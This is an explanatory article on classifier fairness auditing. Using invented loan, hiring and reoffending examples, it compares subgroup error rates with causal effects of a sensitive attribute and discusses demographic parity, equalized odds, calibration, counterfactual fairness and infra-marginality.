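# Do a classifier's highest-error subgroups coincide with those most affected by a sensitive attribute?

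## Errors, disparities and causal effects: what is being compared

A classifier is a computer program that assigns each case to a class, such as "will repay" or "will not repay", after training on past cases with known outcomes. Lenders, hospitals, employers and courts use classifiers to help make decisions about people. These decisions can go against people because of their race, sex or age, so auditors check classifiers for bias. Many audits begin by finding the groups for which the classifier is most often wrong, and it is easy to then assume that discrimination harms these groups most.

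That step is sound only if the people with the highest error rates are also the people whom the attribute affects most. This matters in practice because errors are easier to measure than causal effects. Counting errors requires only predictions and results, while estimating how race or sex affected those results requires assumptions about how they came about, which others may reasonably reject. Kohankhaki, Raza and colleagues (2024) reported in *Practical Guide for Causal Pathways and Sub-group Disparity Analysis* that the two groups coincide in income and mortgage data. Where the groups differ, an audit that follows the errors will focus on people who are merely hard to predict and miss people whose disadvantage the classifier predicts accurately.

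Here a sensitive attribute, written S, is a characteristic such as race, sex or age on which decisions should not improperly depend. A group is everyone who shares a value of S, such as all non-White applicants. A subgroup is a set of people who are alike in other respects, such as all applicants under 40 without a steady job, so it normally includes both White and non-White applicants. Usage varies between authors. Kohankhaki and colleagues use "subgroup" for people with similar estimated causal effects, while Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, use it for people of the same race, ethnicity or gender.

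### A loan example

Suppose a lender has records of 20,000 past applicants, half White (S=0) and half non-White (S=1). Unlike any real lender, it lent to all of them, so the records show whether each applicant repaid (Y=1) or not (Y=0). They also include each applicant's age and whether the applicant had a steady job. All the figures are invented.

| Subgroup | White applicants | Share who repaid | Non-White applicants | Share who repaid |
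|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 or over, steady job | 4,800 | 91% | 2,400 | 89% |
| 40 or over, no steady job | 1,200 | 61% | 1,600 | 59% |
| Under 40, steady job | 3,200 | 81% | 3,600 | 79% |
| Under 40, no steady job | 800 | 51% | 2,400 | 49% |
| All | 10,000 | 81% | 10,000 | 71% |

The lender trains a classifier on age, job and race. The classifier is attribute-aware because it uses race; without race it would be attribute-blind. For each kind of applicant, it computes a score, the estimated probability of repayment, and its prediction Ŷ is "yes" if the score is at least 50%. With these records, it predicts "yes" for everyone except non-White applicants under 40 without a steady job, whose score is 49%. From now on, the lender will approve every applicant with a "yes" and reject the rest.

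### Counting mistakes

A classifier can be wrong in two ways. A false positive here is a yes for someone who goes on to default, and a false negative is a no for someone who would have repaid. True positives and true negatives are the correct answers of each kind. Carey and Wu (2022), in *The Fairness Field Guide*, list the measures that auditors build from these four counts, of which a few are enough for most audits:

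- Accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct.
- Precision is true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives), the share of approved applicants who repay.
- Recall, or the true positive rate, is true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives), the share of good borrowers whom the lender approves. The false negative rate is the remainder.
- The false positive rate is false positives ÷ (false positives + true negatives), the share of defaulters whom the lender approves.

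Over all 20,000 records, the loan classifier has an accuracy of 76%, a precision of 80% and a recall of 92%. An audit then computes the same measures for each group, which Pfohl and colleagues call disaggregated evaluation.

| Measure | White | Non-White |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 100% | 76% |
| Accuracy | 81% | 71% |
| Precision | 81% | 78% |
| Recall | 100% | 83% |
| False positive rate | 100% | 58% |

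Averages over a whole group can hide differences between its subgroups, so a finer audit repeats the count within each one. The classifier is wrong about 49% of applicants under 40 without a steady job, against about 10% of older applicants with steady jobs. The error rate in the younger subgroup is the same for both races, so comparing accuracy alone would miss a difference in the kind of error. Every mistake among the White applicants in this subgroup is a loan to someone who defaults, while every mistake among the non-White applicants is the refusal of someone who would have repaid.

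### From raw gaps to causal effects

The raw difference between two groups in how often something happens goes by the name of total variation. For repayment it is

Total variation = P(Y=1 | S=1) − P(Y=1 | S=0),

where the vertical bar means "among people with". In the loan records this comes to 71% − 81%, or −10 points. The figure describes the two groups as they are. It may reflect differences in who belongs to them as well as anything that race did, a point that *Causal Fairness Analysis of ADHD Status and High School STEM Outcomes* (2026) makes with a school example: if diagnosis rates vary with family background, and background also affects science grades, then pupils with and without a diagnosis will get different grades even if the condition changes nothing.

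The effect of race on an applicant is the difference between two potential outcomes: Y(1), whether the applicant would repay if non-White, and Y(0), whether the same applicant would repay if White. (What it would mean to change someone's race is disputed.) Nobody can compute this effect for an individual because, as *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests* (2015) notes, only one of the two potential outcomes is ever observed. Researchers instead estimate average effects, which requires assumptions.

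They usually write those assumptions as a causal diagram, with an arrow from each possible cause to what it may affect. Leaving out an arrow is a stronger assumption than drawing one, because it rules out an influence. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) offers a template, the standard fairness model, that sorts all variables other than the attribute and the outcome into mediators and confounders. Mediators lie on a path from the attribute to the outcome. In the loan example, having a steady job is a mediator, because employers who discriminate leave non-White applicants with fewer steady jobs, and people without steady jobs repay less often. Confounders are linked to both the attribute and the outcome but are not consequences of the attribute. Age is a confounder, because younger applicants are more likely to be non-White and younger borrowers repay less often.

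Confounding can hide an effect as well as create the appearance of one. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) gives the hypothetical example of a system that recommends which teachers a school should fire. The firing rate is 5.8% both for teachers with weak classes and for teachers with strong ones, so the total variation is zero. But weak classes are mostly in poor neighbourhoods, where the system rarely recommends firing anyone. If every teacher had a weak class, the rate would be 13%, and if every teacher had a strong class, it would be 4.4%.

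Zhang and Bareinboim (2018), in *Fairness in Decision-Making*, showed how to split total variation into three parts, one for each kind of path in the diagram. M(s) is the value the mediator would take if the attribute were s, and Y(s, m) is the value the outcome would take if the attribute were s and the mediator were m.

The direct effect is the change in the outcome when the attribute changes and the mediators stay as they were:

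Direct = P(Y(1, M(0))=1 | S=0) − P(Y(0)=1 | S=0).

The indirect effect leaves the attribute alone and moves the mediators to where they would have been under the other value:

Indirect = P(Y(0, M(1))=1 | S=0) − P(Y(0)=1 | S=0).

The spurious effect is the difference that would remain between the groups if everyone had the same value of the attribute:

Spurious = P(Y(0)=1 | S=1) − P(Y(0)=1 | S=0).

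None of these is visible in the records as it stands. If the diagram is right and no confounder is missing from the data, however, each reduces to ordinary rates. With m for the job and z for age, and each sum running over all combinations of the two, Zhang and Bareinboim's formulas become

Direct = Σ [P(Y=1 | S=1, m, z) − P(Y=1 | S=0, m, z)] × P(m | S=0, z) × P(z | S=0)

Indirect = Σ P(Y=1 | S=0, m, z) × [P(m | S=1, z) − P(m | S=0, z)] × P(z | S=0)

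Spurious = Σ P(Y=1 | S=0, m, z) × P(m | S=0, z) × [P(z | S=1) − P(z | S=0)].

In the loan example, non-White applicants repay 2 points less often than White applicants within every subgroup, so the direct effect is −2 points. "Direct" means only that the effect doesn't pass through any recorded variable, so it would include the effect of worse loan terms for non-White borrowers if the terms weren't recorded. A steady job adds 30 points to the chance of repayment, and 60% of non-White applicants have one compared with 80% of White applicants, so the indirect effect is −6 points. Being 40 or over adds 10 points, and 40% of non-White applicants are in that age group compared with 60% of White applicants, so the spurious effect is −2 points. The three effects add up to the total difference of −10 points.

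This plain sum works because each factor adds the same amount whatever the others are. In general the parts fit together with some of them measured in reverse, from S=1 to S=0:

Total variation = Direct(0→1) − Indirect(1→0) − Spurious(1→0).

A second version of the formula starts from the non-White applicants and can divide the same gap differently. The total variation in the lender's approvals is −24 points, and the formula above assigns 8 points each to the direct, indirect and spurious parts. The second version assigns all 24 to the direct part, because every refused non-White applicant would get the loan if the lender changed only the entry for race. Both splits are correct, but they use different starting points, so auditors who quote one should say which starting point they used.

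Two gaps of similar size may have different causes. In admission records from the University of California, Berkeley, men had a 14-point advantage. Plečko and Bareinboim reproduce this gap with a model in which men are 20 points more likely to apply to departments whose admission rates are 70 points higher. Multiplying these two differences gives the full 14 points, and the direct effect of sex is zero. For the Adult data, 1994 US census records used to predict income, *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) reports a gap of about 19 points between women and men. Under the causal diagram it uses, about 16 of those points are a direct effect of sex.

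All these effects are averages over a group, while an audit of subgroups needs the effect among people with particular characteristics. This is the conditional average effect, which *Recursive Partitioning for Heterogeneous Causal Effects* (2015) writes as

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x],

the average difference between the two potential outcomes among people whose characteristics X equal x. The method comes from studies of treatments such as drugs or training programmes, with the sensitive attribute now in the place of the treatment. It rests on three assumptions that *Explaining Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Causal Forests and the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (2026) still lists as standard. Consistency means that the recorded outcome is the potential outcome for the person's actual group. Positivity means that each kind of person occurs in both groups. Unconfoundedness means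 that, among people with the same characteristics, group membership is unrelated to the potential outcomes.

The effect of a sensitive attribute depends on which variables X includes. For loan applicants under 40, the effect of being non-White is −8 points, partly because race also changes their chance of having a steady job. For applicants under 40 without a steady job, the effect is −2 points, because holding job status fixed leaves only the direct effect.

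### Five meanings of "most affected"

In an audit report, the people "most affected" by a classifier could be identified using any of five quantities. The values for applicants under 40 without a steady job are as follows.

| Quantity | What it measures | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Error level | The share of a subgroup that the classifier gets wrong | The classifier is wrong about 49% of these applicants. |
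| Error gap | The difference in an error rate between the two groups | The lender refuses every non-White applicant who would have repaid and no such White applicant, a gap of 100 points in false negatives. |
| Effect on the outcome | How much the recorded outcome would change if the attribute were different | Being non-White lowers the chance of repayment by 2 points. |
| Effect on the prediction | How much the classifier's output would change if the attribute were different | Changing the entry from White to non-White turns every approval into a refusal. |
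| Effect on error | How much the chance of a mistake would change if the attribute were different | The chance of some mistake stays at 49%, but for someone who would repay either way, the chance of a wrongful refusal rises from 0 to 100%. |

The cut-off turns a 2-point effect on the outcome into a 100-point effect on the prediction. In *Mind the Gap*, Plecko and Bareinboim (2024) describe a firm that hired 49% of women and 51% of men. The most accurate yes-or-no classifier for those records rejects all women and accepts all men. They also prove that, under the standard fairness model, the attribute's effects on the best possible probability score equal its effects on the outcome, so any excess in the final prediction arises when the score is converted to a yes or no. The cut-off can also shrink a gap. In the three other loan subgroups, it turns a 2-point difference in scores into no difference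 in approvals.

Taking race out of the inputs would remove its direct effect on the prediction but little else. Applicants under 40 without a steady job have a combined repayment rate of 49.5%, so a classifier that doesn't use race rejects all of them, White and non-White. It then approves 92% of White applicants and 76% of non-White applicants. The remaining 16-point gap arises through job and age.

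The effect on error is the least familiar of the five. *Equality of Opportunity in Classification* (Zhang and Bareinboim, also 2018) works it out for COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. For a White defendant who does not reoffend, the direct effect is the change in the chance of a "high risk" label when the classifier receives a different race but the same prior convictions and other details. Indirect and spurious effects follow the other paths. Together, the three effects account for the whole error gap between groups with the same true outcome, but the gap alone doesn't show how much each contributes. For example, suppose that race, prior convictions and a demographic variable always take the same value in a toy population. A classifier that uses just one of them can have a 100-point gap in false positives whichever one it uses, though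 only one of these three classifiers uses race itself.

### Four fairness criteria

Researchers have turned some of these quantities into tests that a classifier should pass. Demographic parity requires the same rate of positive predictions in both groups:

P(Ŷ=1 | S=0) = P(Ŷ=1 | S=1).

The loan classifier fails, at 100% against 76%. So would a perfect one, which would approve the 81% and the 71% who repay. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, objected to the criterion partly on this ground and proposed equalized odds, which compares only people with the same true outcome:

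P(Ŷ=1 | S=0, Y=y) = P(Ŷ=1 | S=1, Y=y), for y = 0 and y = 1.

Both the true positive rate and the false positive rate must then match. A perfect classifier passes, and the lender's fails on both counts.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) defines scores as calibrated if, in each group, about 49% of the people who receive a score of, say, 49% turn out positive. The lender's scores are exactly calibrated because they are the repayment rates in the records.

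Counterfactual fairness, which Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, introduced, is a causal test. A prediction passes if its distribution for a given individual would be the same had that individual belonged to the other group, with everything that follows from group membership changed as well:

P(Ŷ(s)=1 | X=x, S=s) = P(Ŷ(s′)=1 | X=x, S=s).

Both versions of the loan classifier fail. The attribute-blind version fails because it uses the applicant's job, which race affects. A classifier that used age alone would pass, but with these records it would approve everybody, and its accuracy would be a quarter of a point lower.

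Demographic parity limits the raw gap in predictions, equalized odds limits the error gap, and counterfactual fairness limits the sensitive attribute's effect on the prediction. None of the four criteria limits the error level or the attribute's effect on the outcome. An auditor who assumes that the worst-predicted subgroup is also the most disadvantaged treats these two quantities as the same. In the loan records, the effect on the outcome is 2 points in all four subgroups when age and job are held fixed, while the error level ranges from about 10% to 49%.

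## When high error and a large effect must go together, and when they cannot

Real effects usually vary more across subgroups than those in the loan records, and whether a classifier's errors rise with the effect depends on how the effect varies. The arithmetic for a single subgroup shows when they do.

Take a firm's past hiring decisions, and a subgroup of applicants who are alike in everything on record except sex, half of them women (S=0) and half men (S=1). The firm hired a share p0 of the women and a share p1 of the men. If nothing unrecorded confounds the comparison, the direct effect of sex on the outcome in this subgroup is

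t = p1 − p0.

The best possible attribute-aware classifier gives each sex its more common outcome, so it is wrong about everyone who had the less common one:

Attribute-aware error = ½ [min(p0, 1 − p0) + min(p1, 1 − p1)].

An attribute-blind classifier cannot tell these applicants apart and has to give them all the same answer. The best it can do is to choose the answer that is more common overall:

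Attribute-blind error = min(p̄, 1 − p̄), where p̄ = (p0 + p1)/2.

Both errors are irreducible, so more data would not lower them. The firm is hypothetical, and the hiring results below follow from these three formulas.

### Why the two often coincide

The odds of an outcome are p/(1 − p), and many statistical models, logistic regression among them, work with the logarithm of the odds. Suppose that being a man adds a constant b to the log-odds of being hired in every subgroup. With b = 0.4, a man's odds are about 1.5 times those of a woman with the same record. A fixed step in log-odds moves the probability most when the outcome is uncertain, because the slope of the probability at any point is p(1 − p). For small b, then,

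t ≈ b × p(1 − p).

The product p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and falls towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1. Irreducible error follows the same pattern, since outcomes with a probability near 50% are the hardest to predict. The exact figures for b = 0.4 are as follows.

| Women hired | Men hired | Effect on the outcome | Error level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.3% | 2.3 points | 6.1% |
| 20% | 27.2% | 7.2 points | 23.6% |
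| 50% | 59.9% | 9.9 points | 45.1% |
| 80% | 85.6% | 5.6 points | 17.2% |
| 95% | 96.6% | 1.6 points | 4.2% |

For the best attribute-blind classifier, ranking subgroups by effect gives the same order as ranking them by error for any constant b other than zero, because the effect and the error both shrink steadily as the two hiring rates move away from 50%. For an attribute-aware classifier, the two rankings also agree, except where the women's rate is below 50% and the men's is above it. This exception hardly matters when b is small, but it matters a good deal when b is 4, which multiplies the odds by 55. At that value, a subgroup with hiring rates of 12% and 88% has an effect of 76 points and an error of 12%, while one with rates of 50% and 98% has a smaller effect, 48 points, and a larger error, 26%.

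So error and effect can coincide for a reason that has little to do with where a firm discriminates. In the table, the firm favours men equally in every row, as measured by odds, and the middle row stands out only because those applicants had an even chance to begin with. An auditor who estimates effects with a logistic regression that holds b constant has built the coincidence into the method. The same mechanism could produce at least part of the agreement that Kohankhaki and colleagues reported, if the effect of race in their data is roughly constant in log-odds.

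### Two limits

Discrimination need not be constant in log-odds. For example, a firm may treat men and women alike for most jobs but hardly ever hire women for one. Two inequalities show what we can infer from errors in such cases.

Suppose that men do better, so that t is positive (if women do better, swap the labels). Consider the crude rule that says yes to every man and no to every woman. It is wrong about the women whom the firm hired, a share p0, and about the men whom it turned down, a share 1 − p1. Its error is ½(p0 + 1 − p1), which equals (1 − t)/2. The best attribute-aware classifier does at least as well as this rule, so

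Attribute-aware error ≤ (1 − |t|)/2.

If the effect is 90 points, the error is at most 5%, because knowing an applicant's sex is then nearly enough to predict the decision. The same inequality means that the size of the effect, |t|, can be no more than 1 minus twice the error. If the error is 45%, the effect is at most 10 points. If the error is 50%, the highest this classifier can have, sex makes no difference to the decision.

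For an attribute-blind classifier the limit runs the opposite way. If it says no to everyone, it is wrong about a share p0 of the women and p1 of the men. If it says yes to everyone, the shares are 1 − p0 and 1 − p1. In both cases the two error rates differ by |t|, so the higher one is at least |t| and their average is at least half of that:

Attribute-blind error ≥ |t|/2.

The proof doesn't require a good classifier, so the limit applies to every attribute-blind classifier. Low error is informative because an error of 6%, for example, rules out any effect above 12 points. High error is ambiguous, since a subgroup where the firm in effect tossed a coin has an error of 50% whether or not sex had any influence.

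This limit is a special case of a theorem in Zhao and Gordon's *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019). If a classifier satisfies demographic parity, its error rates on the two groups must add up to at least the difference between the groups' base rates. Within each group, the share of positive predictions can differ from the share of positive outcomes by at most the error rate. Demographic parity makes the share of positive predictions the same in both groups, so the two error rates together must cover the gap between the base rates. In the extreme case where the attribute and the outcome always match, a classifier that gives everyone the same answer is right about all of one group and wrong about all of the other.

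Zhao and Gordon add the two groups' error rates without weighting them by group size, whereas a subgroup's overall error does weight them. Suppose that women make up only 5% of a subgroup in which the firm hired 95% of the men and 5% of the women. The best attribute-blind classifier predicts that everyone was hired. It is wrong about 95% of the women, but its overall error for the subgroup is 9.5%, which few auditors would flag. When the groups are unequal in size, the guaranteed minimum error falls from |t|/2 to |t| times the smaller group's share.

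Other inputs can also reveal the attribute. In a subgroup split evenly between men and women, with hiring rates of 5% for one sex and 95% for the other, an attribute-blind classifier is wrong half the time. If it also receives an input that plays no part in hiring but matches the applicant's sex in 90% of cases, such as a hobby, it can use that input in place of sex, and its error drops to 14%. Pfohl and colleagues describe the case where the inputs almost completely reveal a person's group. The best attribute-blind classifier then behaves like the best attribute-aware one, whatever the causal structure, so its low error is not evidence that the attribute has a small effect.

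### Four subgroups in different orders

Four subgroups, each half women and half men, show how far the rankings can diverge. In A the firm hired 50% of both sexes. In B it hired 5% of the women and 95% of the men, in C 45% and 65%, and in D 5% and 7%. As in the loan example, a classifier predicts "yes" when its score is at least 50%. The error gap here is the difference between the classifier's error rates for women and men.

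| Quantity | A (50%, 50%) | B (5%, 95%) | C (45%, 65%) | D (5%, 7%) | Largest to smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on the outcome | 0 points | 90 points | 20 points | 2 points | B, C, D, A |
| Attribute-aware: error level | 50% | 5% | 40% | 6% | A, C, D, B |
| Attribute-aware: effect on the prediction | 0 points | 100 points | 100 points | 0 points | B and C, then A and D |
| Attribute-aware: error gap | 0 points | 0 points | 10 points | 2 points | C, D, then A and B |
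| Attribute-blind: error level | 50% | 50% | 45% | 6% | A and B, C, D |
| Attribute-blind: effect on the prediction | 0 points | 0 points | 0 points | 0 points | All equal |
| Attribute-blind: error gap | 0 points | 90 points | 20 points | 2 points | B, C, D, A |

An auditor who ranks subgroups by the attribute-aware classifier's error level would start with A, where sex has no effect, and leave B until last. The error gap wouldn't flag B either. The classifier misclassifies 5% of the women and 5% of the men there, so the gap is zero, although the errors are of opposite kinds, as in the loan example.

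Under the attribute-blind classifier, B ranks near the top for error, but level with A. The two differ in the error gap between women and men, which equals the effect on the outcome in every column. When everyone in a subgroup gets the same answer, the classifier's error rates for women and men are their hiring rates, or 100% minus those rates, so the gap is |t|. The auditor is therefore comparing the recorded outcomes of similar men and women, which doesn't require a classifier. Pfohl and colleagues extend the idea to whole populations by reweighting the data until the groups have the same mix of inputs, then comparing performance again. For an attribute-blind model, any remaining difference is evidence that group membership carries information about the outcome beyond those inputs.

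Another possible test is to train one classifier with the attribute and one without it, and look for subgroups where their errors differ. In the table, this picks out B, where leaving out sex raises the error by 45 points, and C, where the increase is 5 points. But the comparison detects an effect only when one sex's hiring rate is above 50% and the other's is below. If the firm hired 55% of the women and 95% of the men, both classifiers would predict that everyone would be hired and have an error of 25%, so the comparison would miss the 40-point effect.

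Measuring the error of the scores instead of the yes-or-no answers solves that problem. If the classifier can't use sex, the best score for everyone in the subgroup is p̄, which is t/2 away from the true rate for each sex. Leaving out sex therefore raises the average squared difference between score and outcome by exactly t²/4, and ranking the four subgroups by this increase gives the same order as ranking them by effect. *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024) calculates how much a predictor's loss increases when the direct, indirect or spurious effect of an attribute is removed. In the real datasets it examines, removing such effects almost always reduces accuracy.

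Because of the cut-off, subgroups can rank differently by the effect on the prediction than by the effect on the score. Rounding the scores to yes or no raises the effect from 90 to 100 points in B and from 20 to 100 in C, which Plecko and Bareinboim call bias amplification. In D it lowers the effect from 2 points to zero, which they call bias amelioration. A small effect can change the prediction only if the scores are close to the cut-off. So when effects are small and the cut-off is 50%, the people whose predictions depend on the attribute have scores near 50%, and the classifier often gets them wrong. There may be few such people. In intensive-care records from a Boston hospital, with a cut-off that selected the half of patients at highest risk, Plecko and Bareinboim found that rounding made a large difference along the direct path for only a small minority of patients.

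### When a group criterion can stand in for a causal one

Auditors more often compare whole groups than narrow subgroups, and they would like to know whether passing such a comparison means that the attribute has no effect on the prediction. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, showed that the answer depends on how the attribute and the recorded outcome came to be associated. They considered three ways:

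- Measurement error: the attribute affects how the outcome is recorded. For example, police may be more likely to report and prosecute crimes by members of one race, even if both races commit crimes at the same rate.
- Selection on the label: the attribute and the outcome both affect who is in the data. Sick people are more likely to have laboratory tests, and so are richer people.
- Selection on predictors: the attribute and the other inputs both affect who is in the data. A bank has records only of its own customers, who may have chosen it because of their finances and their background.

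They proved that under measurement error, a classifier is counterfactually fair if and only if it satisfies demographic parity. Under selection on the label, the matching criterion is equalized odds, and under selection on predictors, it is calibration. Calibration here requires only that, among people who receive the same prediction, the rate of positive outcomes is the same in both groups, not that scores match the actual rates.

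An invented example illustrates all three results. Two groups each contain 100 people at low risk and 100 at high risk, and group membership does not affect risk. In both groups, 20% of low-risk people and 60% of high-risk people reoffend. A classifier flags every high-risk person. It is counterfactually fair, because nobody's flag would change if they belonged to the other group. One group's records are complete and correct, but the other's have a single fault.

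| Records | Flagged | True positive rate | False positive rate | Positive among flagged | Positive among unflagged | Error level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50% | 75% | 33% | 60% | 20% | 30% |
| Half of the reoffenders appear as non-reoffenders (measurement error) | 50% | 75% | 44% | 30% | 10% | 40% |
| Half of the non-reoffenders are missing (selection on the label) | 57% | 75% | 33% | 75% | 33% | 29% |
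| Half of the low-risk people are missing (selection on predictors) | 67% | 86% | 50% | 60% | 20% | 33% |

Each faulty row matches the correct row on the criterion that Anthis and Veitch predict. With measurement error, the share of people flagged is the same as in the correct row. With selection on the label, both of the rates that equalized odds compares are the same. With selection on predictors, flagged people have the same outcomes as in the correct row, and so do unflagged people. The error level differs from the correct row's in every faulty row, even though the classifier treats the groups identically throughout.

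The proof traces paths in the causal diagram. Two variables are associated if an open path connects them. A path is closed at any variable where two of its arrows meet head to head, unless the data are restricted to certain values of that variable or the auditor compares only people who share a value of it. Holding any other variable on the path fixed closes the path.

With measurement error, the path from risk to group is risk → offence → record ← group. The path is closed at the record, so risk is unrelated to group, and a classifier that uses only risk flags both groups equally often. Equalized odds compares people with the same record, which opens the path. In the example, some people recorded as non-reoffenders in the group with faulty records did reoffend. Many of them are at high risk, and flagging them raises the classifier's false positive rate from 33% to 44%.

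When selection depends on the label, the path from risk to group is risk → outcome → inclusion ← group. This path is open because the data contain only people who were included, so the groups differ in risk. Comparing people with the same outcome closes it. When selection depends on predictors, the path is risk → inclusion ← group, which does not pass through the outcome. People with the same outcome but from different groups can therefore still differ in risk, so the groups' error rates differ. Comparing people with the same prediction works because the prediction reflects everything about risk that the classifier uses.

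An error-rate criterion therefore works in only one of the three cases: when the outcome is correctly recorded and accounts for the whole connection between the inputs and the group. Pfohl and colleagues get a similar result from a different analysis. Among six causal structures without selection, they find only one in which the best model is certain to satisfy separation, a version of equalized odds for scores. In that structure, the inputs have the same distribution in both groups among people with the same outcome, and separation is guaranteed only if the model doesn't use the sensitive attribute.

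Anthis and Veitch checked their results on the Adult income data. They randomly assigned people to two groups, changed the recorded race of many people in one group to imitate an effect of the attribute on the inputs, and introduced each of the three faults in turn. For their counterfactually fair classifier, the gap in the criterion predicted for each fault was below half a percentage point, while the gaps in the other two criteria ranged from 8 to 82 points. The groups and faults were artificial, so these results confirm the reasoning but don't show how often real data fit one of the three diagrams.

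The same experiment shows how misleading a classifier's error rate can be when the data contain measurement error. On those data, the fair classifier was 77% accurate, while an ordinary classifier that used the attribute was 83% accurate. On the data without measurement error, the fair classifier was more accurate, at 82% to 80%.

### What the equivalences leave out

The theorem rests on three assumptions. Anthis and Veitch call the first a "purely spurious" association, meaning that once a person's group is known, inputs that the group affects carry no further information about the outcome. This rules out mediators, such as the steady job in the loan example, and therefore all indirect effects on the outcome. The attribute may still affect the record directly, as it does under measurement error. If the hiring gap in subgroup B arose from such a direct effect, demographic parity would be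 the criterion to use. The attribute-aware classifier fails it by 100 points despite having only 5% error, and the attribute-blind one passes it with 50% error.

The second assumption is that nothing confounds the attribute with the inputs or the outcome, as age does in the loan records. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022) argue in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness* that models of this kind usually treat the attribute as if an experimenter had assigned it at random. For law school admissions, such a model implies that the men who applied would still have applied if they had been born female, and would have had the same range of grades as the women who did apply. That is hard to believe if some women were discouraged from applying.

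The assumption can fail for photographs, where the error gap can be large even when the sensitive attribute has little effect on the prediction. In *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026) used an image editor to change the apparent sex of faces in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and kept 230 edited images that human judges accepted. The edits changed a standard blond-hair classifier's prediction for 10.3% of the faces. Training the classifier to give the same prediction for both versions of a face reduced this to 2.5%, but the equalized-odds gap between women and men grew from 47 to 51 points. The researchers attribute this to features such as hair length, which are correlated with sex in the photographs but not caused by the facial traits that the editor changed. When they altered hair length instead, predictions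 changed for 20% of the images with the retrained classifier and 15% with the standard one. A training method that reduced this reliance on hair length lowered the gap to 13 points and kept the rate of changed predictions at 4.4%.

Narrowing the error gap doesn't necessarily reduce the attribute's effect on predictions by much either. On a second face dataset, where the task was to detect smiles, the most successful established method for equalizing error rates cut the gap from 7.7 to 2.2 points, but changing the person's sex still altered 16% of predictions, down from 18%.

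The third assumption, faithfulness, is that effects do not cancel out exactly. Without it, a counterfactually fair classifier still satisfies the matching criterion, but a classifier that satisfies the criterion need not be counterfactually fair. Suppose half of all applicants, men and women alike, play a team sport, and a classifier accepts the men who play and the women who don't. It accepts 50% of each sex, so it satisfies demographic parity, but every applicant would get the opposite decision if their sex were different and their sporting habits were the same. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, proved that no set of such statistical criteria puts any general limit on how many people's predictions would change if their sensitive attribute were different. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, similarly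 points out that for any classifier that satisfies demographic parity, there is some causal model that fits the data equally well and in which the classifier is counterfactually unfair.

Researchers usually defend faithfulness by arguing that exact cancellation would rarely happen by chance. That argument is weaker when developers have adjusted a classifier until the groups' rates matched, because the adjustment may have produced the cancellation.

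## Why error rates differ between groups without direct discrimination

A classifier can be wrong more often about one group than another even if it uses everyone's exact risk and treats people at equal risk alike. For this reason, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, warn against assuming that a gap in error rates comes from a fault in the design or the data. Developers who adjust a classifier until its error rates match across groups usually make this assumption.

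### Different mixes of risk

In the reoffending example above, 20% of low-risk people and 60% of high-risk people reoffend in both groups, and the classifier flags anyone whose risk is at least 50%. The two groups had the same share of high-risk people. Suppose instead that half of group 1 is high-risk but only a fifth of group 2 is. Each group has 1,000 people.

| | Group 1 (50% high risk) | Group 2 (20% high risk) |
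|---|---|---|
| Non-reoffenders | 600 | 720 |
| Non-reoffenders with a flag | 200 | 80 |
| False positive rate | 33% | 11% |
| Reoffenders | 400 | 280 |
| Reoffenders without a flag | 100 | 160 |
| False negative rate | 25% | 57% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 60% | 60% |
| Overall error | 30% | 24% |

The sensitive attribute has no direct effect on reoffending or on the prediction. The false positive rate is three times as high in group 1 as in group 2 only because a larger share of group 1's non-reoffenders are high-risk. False negatives are more common in group 2, where a larger share of reoffenders come from the low-risk majority.

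In an earlier version of the paper, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) call this the problem of infra-marginality. An error rate averages over everyone in a group, including people far from the cut-off, so it depends on how many people are at each level of risk as well as on how the classifier treats them. *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) points out that police could therefore lower a group's false positive rate by arresting more innocent people, whom the classifier would then rate as low-risk. If they arrested another 1,500 low-risk members of group 1, its mix of risks would match group 2's and its false positive rate would fall from 33% to 11%, although nobody would be better off.

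Forcing the two groups' false positive rates to match would increase the classifier's error. Raising group 2's rate to 33% would require flagging a quarter of its low-risk members, which would increase the group's overall error from 24% to 36%. Lowering group 1's rate to 11% would require leaving two-thirds of its high-risk members unflagged, which would increase that group's overall error from 30% to 37%. In one of the synthetic datasets in *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019), a constraint meant to equalize the share of positive predictions that are wrong increased that share in both groups.

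The attribute may still have an indirect effect. If members of group 1 are more often at high risk because employers turn them away, group membership raises their reoffending rate by 12 points, from 28% to 40%. If the groups differ only because one is younger, group membership has no effect. The error rates are the same in both cases, so an auditor can't tell from them which case is true.

### Noise, bias and variance

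Real classifiers don't know everyone's exact risk, and their inaccuracies can add to an error gap between groups. In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) split each group's error into three components. They call the error gap the "discrimination level", whatever its cause.

Their definitions compare three predictions for a given kind of person. The optimal prediction is the one wrong least often. The main prediction is the majority vote of all the classifiers that the same method would produce from different random training sets. The actual prediction comes from one such classifier.

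- Noise is how often the optimal prediction is wrong. It is the irreducible error.
- Bias is 1 if the main prediction differs from the optimal one, and 0 if they agree.
- Variance is how often an actual prediction differs from the main one.

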